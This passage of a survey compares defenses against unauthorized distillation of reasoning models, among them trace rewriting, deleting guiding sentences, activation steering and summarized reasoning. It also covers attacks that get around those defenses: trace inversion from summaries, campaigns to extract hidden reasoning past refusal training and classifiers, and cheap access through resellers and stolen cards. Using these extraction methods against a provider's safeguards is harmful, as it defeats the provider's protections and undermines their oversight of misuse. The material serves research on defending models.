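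*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces PART, a method that makes two changes to a trace. The first is to remove self-talk such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's see", which tells a reader little but has a large influence on the student. Training changes the student most where it gave the next token a low probability, and Ding and colleagues found that words like "Hmm" and "Wait" stay less predictable than the average token throughout training.

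The second change moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. People are used to this order, since mathematicians often state a lemma before proving it. But a student that imitates it has to state a result before doing the calculation. Here is an invented trace with both changes:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Okay, let's see. 12 boxes of 3 pens is 12 × 3 = 36 pens. Wait, 6 of them are broken. So 36 − 6 = 30. The answer is 30. | 30 pens work. There are 36 pens in total, since 12 boxes of 3 pens is 12 × 3 = 36. 6 of them are broken, and 36 − 6 = 30. The answer is 30. |

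In one of the paper's real examples, "But wait, let me verify this again to be sure" becomes "Verification is necessary to ensure accuracy".

GPT-4o made the first set of edits. Ding and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do the same job. Running this model adds about 4% to the computation of a teacher as large as DeepSeek-R1. In a survey of 31 people, most judged the edited traces about as informative as the originals, and they clearly preferred the edited traces to summaries.

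These are the results for students trained on 17,000 original or edited traces. The last column averages four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

| Student | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.6% → 59.1% | 15.0% → 8.8% | 32.4% → 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.1% → 70.9% | 21.0% → 12.3% | 46.0% → 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6% → 82.3% | 43.8% → 25.8% | 60.8% → 49.8% |
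| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% → 89.7% | 54.2% → 46.9% | 69.8% → 63.7% |

Every student lost accuracy, but the largest still solved nine in ten MATH-500 problems. More data did not make up for the edits. A 7B mathematics model averaged 43.6% after training on 114,000 edited traces, less than the 49.9% it reached with 17,000 original ones.

### Rewriting the whole trace

PART keeps most of the teacher's wording. A more drastic option is to have a second language model rewrite everything except the answer. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, first tried the obvious instruction, which was to make the trace unhelpful for distillation and keep the answer correct. They then searched for a better one:

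1. A language model proposes new instructions, based on how well earlier ones worked.
2. The rewriter applies each instruction to 100 GSM8K traces.
3. Three small proxy students train on the rewritten traces, and the instruction's score is their average loss of accuracy.

After five rounds, the best instruction told the rewriter to use esoteric, formal and densely technical language that obscures the argument for non-specialists. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as in the tests of antidistillation sampling, and the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model. The table gives the students' accuracy on GSM8K:

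| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The paper's main claim is that rewriting reduces student accuracy by up to 61.3%. This figure comes from the last row and is in percentage points. The relative reduction is 82%.

These students did little better when trained on rewritten traces than on bare answers. But a distiller could also keep the undistilled model. Llama-3.2-3B scored 43.5% without distillation in Dao and colleagues' tests, which differ in some details, so the distiller's real loss would be closer to 14 points than to 49.

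The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% on GSM8K and by about 22 points on MATH, because the larger rewriter corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A company that wants to protect its best model has no better model to do the rewriting. Ma and colleagues also tested other combinations:

| Teacher | Rewriter | Teacher's accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 120B | 88.8% → 91.6% | 57.7% → 8.6% |
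| 7B | 20B | 88.8% → 89.3% | 57.7% → 23.6% |
| 7B | 7B | 88.8% → 88.1% | 57.7% → 30.2% |
| 120B | 120B | 93.5% → 93.3% | 54.5% → 19.9% |

The last two rows, where the teacher and the rewriter are the same size, are the better guide for such a company. The teacher's score changes little, and the student's still drops by 27 to 35 points.

It is less clear that people can use the rewritten traces. A language model that graded 150 traces from 1 to 5 gave the rewritten ones 3.83 on average and the originals 4.01. Traces from antidistillation sampling got 2.71. But the winning instruction was explicitly meant to confuse readers who have trouble with technical vocabulary, and a language model has no such trouble.

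Li and colleagues first use a small model to reduce the trace to a list of abstract steps and record which steps depend on which. A simple program then merges neighboring steps at random, up to four at a time, and the teacher turns the list back into dense prose without the intermediate calculations. The program copies the final answer from the original trace. In the pens example, the rewritten trace might read, "The total follows from the number of boxes and their contents, reduced by the defective items, and is 30."

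On GSM8K, this lowered the Llama-3.2-3B student's accuracy from 66.3% to 19.0% and left the teacher's at 90.7%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the same student's accuracy to 28.4%, but it also lowered the teacher's to 71.7%. Just replacing the trace with the list of abstract steps lowered the student's accuracy to 44.3%, so nearly half of the effect came from leaving out detail. The text's naturalness, as scored by a language model, fell by at most 6.2%. That score doesn't measure whether a customer can check the calculation, much of which is missing by design. The editing also roughly doubles the time needed for an answer.

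### Deleting the sentences that guide the reasoning

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) removes a few sentences from a reasoning trace and leaves the others unchanged. The method looks for *thought anchors*, sentences that have an unusually strong influence on the rest of the trace. Many are plans or moments of doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake".

Their method, TARS, finds these sentences through the teacher's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects the model's processing of a new one. Some parts of the model, called receiver heads, repeatedly attend to the same few sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it receives through these heads from sentences at least five places later. The provider then deletes up to $k$ sentences, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then self-checks, using the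 score to set the order within each group. The provider always keeps the description of the problem and the final answer. In the pens example, the first deletion would be "Wait, 6 of them are broken", after which the number 6 appears without explanation.

With the same 7B teacher, TARS lowered student accuracy on GSM8K, and on MATH for two of the three students. Deleting random sentences lowered accuracy much less. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test, TARS had no effect on the students.

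Hartman and colleagues also wanted the edits to be hard to notice. They prove a limit on how far the edited text can diverge from ordinary text of the same length:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{edited}\,\|\,\text{ordinary}) \le k\,m\,\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

Here $k$ is the number of gaps, $m$ is the number of preceding tokens that influence the next one, and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the teacher gives to any token. The proof works because a gap can only affect the $m$ tokens after it, and each of these adds at most $\ln(1/\gamma)$. If the choice of sentences depends on the text, as it does in TARS, the limit also includes a term for how much that choice reveals about the text.

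The formula shows that detectability grows at most in proportion to the number of gaps, but the limit is too loose to guarantee that a distiller won't notice them. With 10 gaps, $m = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma$ at one in a million, the limit on divergence is about 138,000, while a divergence of only 5 allows an almost perfect detector. In practice, ten deletions raised perplexity by 46% on MATH traces and by 150% on the shorter GSM8K traces.

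Readers also notice the gaps. A language model's rating of the MATH traces fell from 4.62 out of 5 to 4.05 after ten deletions and to 2.56 after thirty. On GSM8K, the rating fell from 4.89 to 3.12 after ten deletions.

### Changing the style while the teacher writes

Editing a finished trace takes time. Ngo and Chattopadhyay avoid the second step by pushing the teacher toward an unhelpful style as it writes, without using a proxy student. They prepare a direction for each style by asking the teacher to answer 200 questions both normally and in that style, then averaging the difference between its internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute. During an answer, they add this direction to the activations $x$ in two of the model's layers:

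$$\tilde x = x + \alpha\,\|x\|\,\hat v$$

$\hat v$ is the style direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength, between 0.03 and 0.1 in the experiments. Multiplying by the length of $x$ keeps the change proportional to the size of the activations.

The four styles are terse notes, a digression about something unrelated, a wrong attempt followed by a correction, and heavy jargon. For example, a jargon-style answer about how many diapers a father changes uses the phrase "collective metabolic flux" before reaching the correct answer, five. The system uses a secret key to pick a style for each request, so repeating a question can produce an answer in a different style. The teacher, Gemma-3-12B, generates text as fast as before, and preparing all four directions took less than five minutes.

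Only accounts that the provider suspects of distillation get these answers. Students trained on a mix of the four styles lost roughly 6% to 12% of accuracy in mathematics, and much less on multiple-choice tests. Training on the digressions alone lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 32%. But when only half of the answers were altered, students did about as well as those trained on ordinary text, so the provider has to recognize most of a distiller's queries.

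### A test in which most edits failed

Jiang applied nine defenses to the same set of answers. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The distiller had 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended requests.

The defenses fall into three groups. In the first, another model paraphrased each answer at three strengths, with instructions to keep it correct. In the second, the provider replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones that the teacher wrote on request. In the third, the provider removed the reasoning or cut the answer off after a fixed number of tokens. The first three columns of the table show the student's scores on MATH-500, on the HumanEval+ programming test and on MT-Bench, where a language model rates conversations from 1 to 10. The last column shows the average share of the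 teacher's own scores lost to the defense.

| Defense | Mathematics | Code | Conversation | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | |
| Paraphrase, light | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Paraphrase, medium | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Paraphrase, heavy | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
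| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing achieved almost nothing, and the student's mathematics score was higher with the heaviest version than with no defense. Paraphrasing also broke some of the teacher's code, lowering the teacher's programming score by about 12%. Wrong answers mainly made the student worse at conversation. At the 30% setting, the student's mathematics score fell by about one point while the teacher's fell by almost a quarter, so the defense hurt customers far more than the distiller.

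Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that code was unaffected because a program already contains the logic of its solution. Many of the smaller differences in the table are probably due to chance. With 500 problems, the standard error of a mathematics score is about 2 points, and a single problem on the programming test is worth 0.6 points.

### Why the results disagree

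These papers use "rewriting" to mean different things, and the difference matters because a student can still learn from a clear argument after it is reworded, but can't learn from steps that were removed. Jiang's paraphraser tried to preserve the content. Ma and colleagues chose their rewriting instruction because it harmed students, and Li and colleagues deliberately left out calculations.

The type of trace also matters. Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on MATH-500, as did Ding and colleagues. PART lowered the student's score by 12 points, while the effect of Jiang's paraphrasing ranged from a 2-point gain to a 4-point drop. The student was the same, so its family and size can't explain the difference. But Ding and colleagues used long traces from reasoning models, full of the doubts and checks that PART removes. Jiang's teacher had its reasoning mode off, so its answers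 probably contained far fewer of them.

Another reason is how much the student had to learn. Jiang's student was already a capable instruction-following model, and the paper doesn't report its score before distillation. If training on undefended answers barely improved it, no defense could have removed much improvement. Ma and colleagues' main students were smaller, and two of the three came from a different family than the teacher. But they also found losses in two stronger students, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so some kinds of rewriting can still harm a capable student.

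### Distillers who repair the text

Most of these results are for passive distillers. The table shows which responses the developers tested:

| Defense | Response by the distiller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PART | None tested | |
| *Answer-then-Edit* | None tested | |
| Trace rewriting | Paraphrase with a small model | Student got worse |
| Trace rewriting | Give informative steps more weight | Student got worse |
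| TARS | Ask four times, keep the longest correct answer | No gain |
| TARS | The same, and filter out repetition | Student got worse |
| Style changes | Paraphrase with DIPPER, an older model | Little recovery |
| Style changes | Rewrite with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Traces became easy to learn from |
| Jiang's nine defenses | None tested | |

Asking again doesn't help against TARS because the provider deletes sentences from every answer. Under antidistillation sampling, asking again raised a Gemma 3 1B student's MATH score from 7.9% to 11.0%. The student scored slightly higher under TARS, at 11.9%, so sampling was the stronger defense here. But it had also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 56% to 36% on the training problems.

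The last test of the style changes is the most informative, because it used the kind of model that a serious distiller would have. Ngo and Chattopadhyay told this model to rewrite the answers in plain language, removing anything irrelevant and keeping every calculation, but didn't tell it which styles to expect. The answers in the most damaging styles then became good training data, because these long answers still contained detailed reasoning. Some of the recovery may come from the rewriting model's own knowledge, although it was told not to recompute anything.

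One of the four styles was dense jargon. Ma and colleagues' best instruction also produces dense jargon, and they tested only a small paraphraser against it. A stronger model could probably translate the jargon back into plain language if the steps are still there. PART should be even easier to reverse, since it keeps nearly all of the content and a distiller only has to move the conclusions back. If the provider has removed calculations, both a distiller and a customer who wants to check the answer need a model that can redo them.

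## Does hiding or summarizing the reasoning protect it?

The largest providers go further than editing the trace by keeping it on their own servers and returning only a summary of it with the final answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, calls collecting reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of unauthorized distillation. In Jiang's test, removing the reasoning more than halved the student's mathematics score but did not hurt its programming, so hiding traces should help in at least some subjects. But a summary still contains part of the reasoning, and a distiller may be able to reconstruct the rest.

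### What the APIs return

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all return summaries instead of full reasoning traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues compared summaries from three of the companies' cheaper models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the most concise summaries and GPT-5 mini the longest. Gemini 3.6 Flash's summaries sounded more personal and contained many checks.

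These summaries can be fairly detailed. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that the typical summary from GPT-5.4 mini had about 590 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of the hidden reasoning. They could compare the lengths because OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning and its API reports the number of tokens. O’Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that customers pay for text they can't read and lose an early sign that an agent is going wrong.

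Reports from March 2026 also describe decoy tool definitions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A tool definition tells a model what an outside program does and how to call it. A student trained on text with decoy definitions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

### What the providers' figures measure

Outsiders have sometimes recovered hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an organized attempt that began in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures for how well their newer defenses prevent such recovery.

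Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence points to a drop of around 90% to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. This figure refers to the reasoning tokens they extract. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that number is 10 to 100 times lower than before. The defenses include a two-stage classifier that screens for extraction attempts, and Anthropic says it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

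This figure measures the volume of extraction, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes. A large campaign could also lose most of its data and still have plenty. If a distiller had been collecting 10 million traces, a 99% reduction would leave 100,000. The student models in Ding and colleagues' study improved a lot after training on just 17,000.

OpenAI's figures, from *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November, are success rates in its own tests. Attacking models tried to make the target reveal its hidden reasoning and changed their approach in response to its answers. They saw only what an outside customer would see. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports these averages:

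| What the attack tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

At these rates, 10,000 attempts on earlier requests would succeed 5,400 times against the older model and 20 times against the newer one. The two columns differ in both the model and its safeguards, so we can't tell which made the difference. OpenAI trained the newer model to refuse requests for its reasoning and added classifiers that check inputs and outputs. Each week, it also closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that it links to organized distillation.

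Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also refuses cybersecurity requests. According to Javaheri and colleagues, this reportedly stopped a rival's attempt to copy its skills in that area.

Neither company's figure for hidden reasoning covers a distiller who doesn't try to extract it and instead trains on the answers and summaries that every customer gets.

### Writing a new trace from the summary

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

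Zhang and colleagues' method, *trace inversion*, trains a separate model to write a plausible trace from a question, a summary and an answer:

1. The distiller collects full traces from a model that reveals them, called the *surrogate*. Another model condenses each trace into a summary in the style of the target's API.
2. The inversion model learns to turn these summaries back into full traces.
3. The distiller sends new questions to the target, and the inversion model writes a trace for each answer and summary that comes back. The student trains on these traces and the answers.

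For a question $x$ with summary $b$, answer $y$ and surrogate trace $t$, the loss in the second step is

$$L = -\log p_I(t \mid x, b, y)$$

where $p_I$ is the inversion model's probability for the trace. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the summary and answer as part of the prompt. A version without $b$ handles APIs that return only answers.

The inverted trace doesn't have to match the hidden one. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose real traces average 6,131 tokens. An inversion model trained on a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter surrogate wrote traces that averaged 4,972 tokens and shared about half their words with the originals. A model that was only prompted to write the missing reasoning, without training for the task, produced fewer than 1,000 tokens.

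The main target was GPT-5.4 mini, which received 10,000 questions for a total of $173. The students were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already trained to follow instructions. JEEBench contains harder problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| Training data | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 28.3% |
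| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 27.6% |
| Its summaries and answers | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 48.8% | 63.2% | 11.3% | 19.7% |
| Inverted traces, weak surrogate | 48.3% | 73.2% | 16.8% | 31.6% |
| R1's own traces | 59.6% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 43.7% |
| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate | 52.4% | 76.0% | 19.9% | 43.7% |

The paper highlights the Llama student's score of 52.4% on MATH500, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers themselves. The student scored 42.1% before any of this training, so its gain was about 10 points, and most of the gap between the two trained scores exists because training on the summaries lowered the score.

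The 52.4% also depended on a strong surrogate, R1, which scores 91.6% on MATH500, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4 mini. Training the Llama student directly on R1's traces, which the distiller could already get for free, gave 59.6%, so the queries to GPT-5.4 mini were a waste of money.

A distiller is more likely to need inversion when the only available surrogate is weak. With a weak surrogate, training the Qwen student on the surrogate's own traces made it worse, while training it on inverted traces raised its score by 2 points on MATH500 and 3 on JEEBench. For the Llama student, inversion made no difference on MATH500.

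The attack did better when R1 was the target and the surrogate was the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It raised Qwen's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half the gain from R1's real traces, which raised it to 43.7%. So an attacker who sees only a summary and an answer can get a good part of the benefit of the hidden trace. Without the summary, the score was 29.7%, which suggests that most of the benefit in this setup came from the summary.

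Neither student improved on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, after training on traces inverted from GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the inversion model wrote in a mathematical style that doesn't suit code well. In mathematics, Qwen's score rose from 67.0% with 5,000 queries to 80.8% with 15,000.

### Learning from what an agent does

A model that works as an agent shows the customer every command it runs and every file it edits, as well as its final answer. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained students on these actions and left the reasoning section empty. To preserve each student's own way of reasoning, they added a KL penalty for drifting from its original behavior on text it had written itself. When they switched reasoning back on after training, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher.

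The first test used an open teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks that agents carry out in simulated apps. The teacher's actions raised the success rate of a small student, Qwen3-4B, from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning after the empty section raised it to 35%, so the summaries contributed more than the actions did.

The same method also works on a closed model. Using the visible outputs and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 7% to 48% on AppWorld and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. The student made these large gains without seeing any hidden reasoning, though the experiment doesn't show how much more the full traces would have added.

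### Why a distiller would continue training

The student models in the studies so far stopped training after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because a company trying to build the best possible model would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, for instance, described three rounds of this sequence in developing R1. According to Javaheri and colleagues, all earlier academic work on distillation attacks leaves out reinforcement learning, and so does Anthropic's evaluation in section 5.1.1 of its August 2026 risk report.

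To test whether the second stage is worth the effort, the team trained a range of models on the same mathematics questions using distillation, reinforcement learning, or both in sequence. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The combination beat both, but the team only had enough computing power to test it on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

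The two methods improve different things. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Distillation raised this number most when $k$ was large, so students could solve more problems at least some of the time. Reinforcement learning raised it most at $k = 1$, which is ordinary accuracy. The cross-entropy loss in distillation heavily penalizes a student for giving a low probability to outputs that have a high probability under the teacher, so the student learns to spread its probability over many approaches. Reinforcement learning concentrates the probability on approaches that lead to correct answers.

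An invented example shows why distillation and reinforcement learning work well together. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each round of reinforcement learning gives it 8 attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8%, so the student learns almost nothing from this problem. If distillation raises the success rate per attempt, $p$, to 5%, that chance becomes 34%. With worse training data that raises $p$ to only 3%, it is still 22%. The worse data slows the student down at first, but the student still succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to build on those successes.

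This matters for every defense that degrades the training data. A student's accuracy right after distillation may be low while its chance of an occasional success is already high enough.

### Poisoned traces after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues first applied the longer training to antidistillation sampling. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the student was Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used the defense at three strengths, which removed 10%, 30% and 86% of the teacher's original accuracy.

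After distillation alone, students of the poisoned teacher did worse than a student of the ordinary teacher, so the defense looked effective. After reinforcement learning, the students from the low and mild settings almost matched the ordinary teacher's student. They also did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the poisoned traces had still helped the distiller.

Only the strongest setting caused lasting harm, which the team attributes to how bad the teacher had become. A provider could not sell a model that had lost 86% of its accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much. The low and mild settings cover most of the range that Libon and colleagues considered practical.

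The test used one very small student and an equally modest teacher. But it raises a further problem, which better poisoning can't easily solve because the distiller's second stage of training needs no text from the provider.

### Summaries after reinforcement learning

For summaries, the team used a simpler attack than trace inversion. An *expander*, a weak model with no special training, writes a full trace from the summary and the answer. The student trains on these traces and then goes through reinforcement learning.

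They used an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, so that they could compare expanded traces with real ones. A second model summarized each trace, keeping the main results but omitting the full derivations. The instruction-following version of Llama-3.2-3B then expanded the summaries, and the base version served as the student. Using a Llama student made the test stricter, because some Qwen models improve under reinforcement learning for reasons that don't apply to other model families.

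On MATH500 and Minerva, the harder benchmarks, the student trained on expanded summaries scored lower right after distillation than the student trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two scored essentially the same, and both were well ahead of a student that had skipped distillation. On the easier GSM8K, training on expanded summaries sometimes made the student lose more of its existing ability.

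The team then repeated the attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, using the summaries from their APIs, which the expander first rewrote in a common style. The team also had full traces for the Claude and GPT models, and the expanded summaries again worked about as well as those traces after reinforcement learning. The team made no such comparison for Gemini, so the claim that the attack works equally well on it is an extrapolation from the other models.

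The students had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a serious competitor would train, and every task was in mathematics. The team avoided the providers' most capable models, partly for safety reasons. The team argues that summaries leak information about the reasoning regardless of the student's size, and that distillers are known to target smaller closed models too. Both points are fair, but a larger student might make better use of the details that a summary leaves out.

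Javaheri and colleagues still see some value in summaries. Summaries can keep a model from exposing passwords or other secrets that appear in its reasoning, and they force the distiller to do some extra processing, though running a small expander takes much less compute than reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI also added reinforcement learning to its own comparison of summaries and full traces, and found that the full traces kept an advantage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the experiment in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on an Astra-class teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, one with the summaries that customers see and the other with the exact traces. Both copies then went through a light round of reinforcement learning.

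OpenAI tested them on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One of these, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browsers. These are the scores when the students could use the most computation, about 520,000 weighted tokens:

| Benchmark and stage | Summaries | Exact traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, after distillation | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 points |
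| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro, after distillation | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 points |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 points |

OpenAI concludes that protecting exact reasoning traces limits the transfer of dangerous skills. It is especially concerned that a student model trained on traces from permitted work can gain abilities beyond that work.

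The same numbers also support part of Javaheri and colleagues' argument. On both benchmarks, the summary student did better after light reinforcement learning than the exact-trace student did before it. The summary student's score on SEC-bench Pro rose from 1.5% to 30.6%, so testing it right after distillation would have badly underestimated it. At a much smaller budget of about 16,000 tokens, the summary student was ahead on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, 18.0% to 13.6%.

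### What could explain the difference

The two experiments differ in several ways, and nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time. Other results give some idea of which ones matter.

OpenAI trained its student directly on the summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded them first. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference could matter a great deal. Their Qwen student scored 19.8% on MATH500 when trained directly on summaries from GPT-5.4 mini, and at least 73.2% when trained on the same summaries after inversion. A student that copies summaries probably learns to write a short recap where it should be working through the problem. *CoT-Proxy* avoided this without expansion by placing the summary outside the student's reasoning. OpenAI's result may therefore understate what a distiller could do with the same data.

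OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as light, and more training might have closed the gap. The evidence is mixed, because the first round narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro but widened it on ExploitBench.

**The size of the student and its thinking budget.** OpenAI's student was probably much larger than 3 billion parameters, since it could make use of half a million tokens on a task. Exact traces show how a teacher keeps track of a long investigation and recovers from dead ends, and a summary would leave out much of this. Learning these habits would help most on long tasks, which fits the finding that the exact-trace student lost its lead on ExploitBench at the small thinking budget. The mathematics problems in the other study are far shorter, so its students had less use for such habits.

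Mathematical answers often include a worked solution, which gives an expander a lot to build on. A finished program reveals less of the search that led to it, and inverted traces did not improve programming in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But *CoT-Proxy* reports large gains on software tasks from actions and summaries, so summaries aren't safe just because the task is programming. OpenAI also tested skills that differed from the tasks in the training data, whereas Javaheri and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics. Exact traces may be better at teaching skills that carry over to other tasks.

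The expansion step and the length of the tasks seem the most likely reasons. If so, exact traces are more useful to a distiller who wants an agent for long, difficult work, while for shorter problems a summary reveals most of what the trace would. A fairly simple experiment could test this by training OpenAI's student for longer on expanded summaries and comparing it with the exact-trace student again at each budget. OpenAI says it will continue testing with other students and training methods.

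## Do rate limits and prices make copying too expensive?

A defense doesn't have to make copying impossible. It is enough if copying costs more than the next best way to get the same capability, such as training on an open model's answers, paying experts to write examples, or doing more reinforcement learning. Copying pays only if

$$C_{\text{queries}} + C_{\text{accounts}} + C_{\text{delay}} + C_{\text{training}} < C_{\text{alternative}}$$

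Delay makes copying less worthwhile because a copy loses value when better models come out. Providers can raise the first three terms with prices, account checks and rate limits. At current prices, though, the answers are cheap for any company that can afford to train a large model.

### What the answers cost

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It did not publish their length. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens and cost $480,000 at $15 per million. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a Center for a New American Security paper with the same title as the industry brief mentioned earlier, cites a much higher estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI.

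List prices for output now vary widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* lists $25 per million tokens for Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $40 for that newer, stronger model. The price for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon doubled to $20 on December 1, according to programmer Simon Willison's price list.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | 32 billion tokens | 150 to 400 billion tokens |
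|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $7.50 | $240,000 | $1.1 to $3 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | $20 | $640,000 | $3 to $8 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | $800,000 | $3.8 to $10 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $1,280,000 | $6 to $16 million |

The last column is probably too high, because it charges every token as output, and input tokens cost only a fifth as much.

Many distillers also pay less than the list price. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes resellers who forward requests to Claude and charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic does. At that discount, the $800,000 for Opus 5 falls to between $80,000 and $240,000. Resellers can split a flat $200 subscription among several customers, or collect the $5 credit for new accounts, which buys 100 answers of 2,000 tokens from Opus 5. Some use stolen credit cards. However, a reseller may secretly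 substitute a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers in which a model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with 84% through the official API.

Smaller datasets cost very little. The 10,000 answers from GPT-5.4 mini in Zhang and colleagues' study cost $173. The 17,000 traces in Ding and colleagues' study would contain about 100 million tokens if they were as long as DeepSeek-R1's traces are on average, and would cost $2,600 at the price of Opus 5. The research group Epoch AI estimates that R1's whole supervised fine-tuning dataset had 6.4 billion tokens, which would cost $160,000 at the same price.

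By comparison, the Center for a New American Security says that frontier training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This comparison overstates how much copying saves, because a distiller still has to pay for most of such a run. The teacher's answers replace only some of the data and experimentation. It is fairer to compare the price of a closed model's answers with the price of other data, and traces from open models like R1 are free. A distiller therefore has a reason to pay for a closed model only where it is better than the open ones.

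Raising the price for everyone is a poor deterrent. To make 32 billion tokens cost $100 million, a provider would have to charge $3,125 per million, 125 times the price of Opus 5, and honest customers would have to pay that too. Defenses that reduce what a distiller can use also raise the distiller's cost per useful token, without changing the price list. For example, the drop in harvested data that Anthropic reported in October would make each useful token 10 to 100 times as expensive for a distiller who spends the same amount.

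### Quotas and the many-accounts problem

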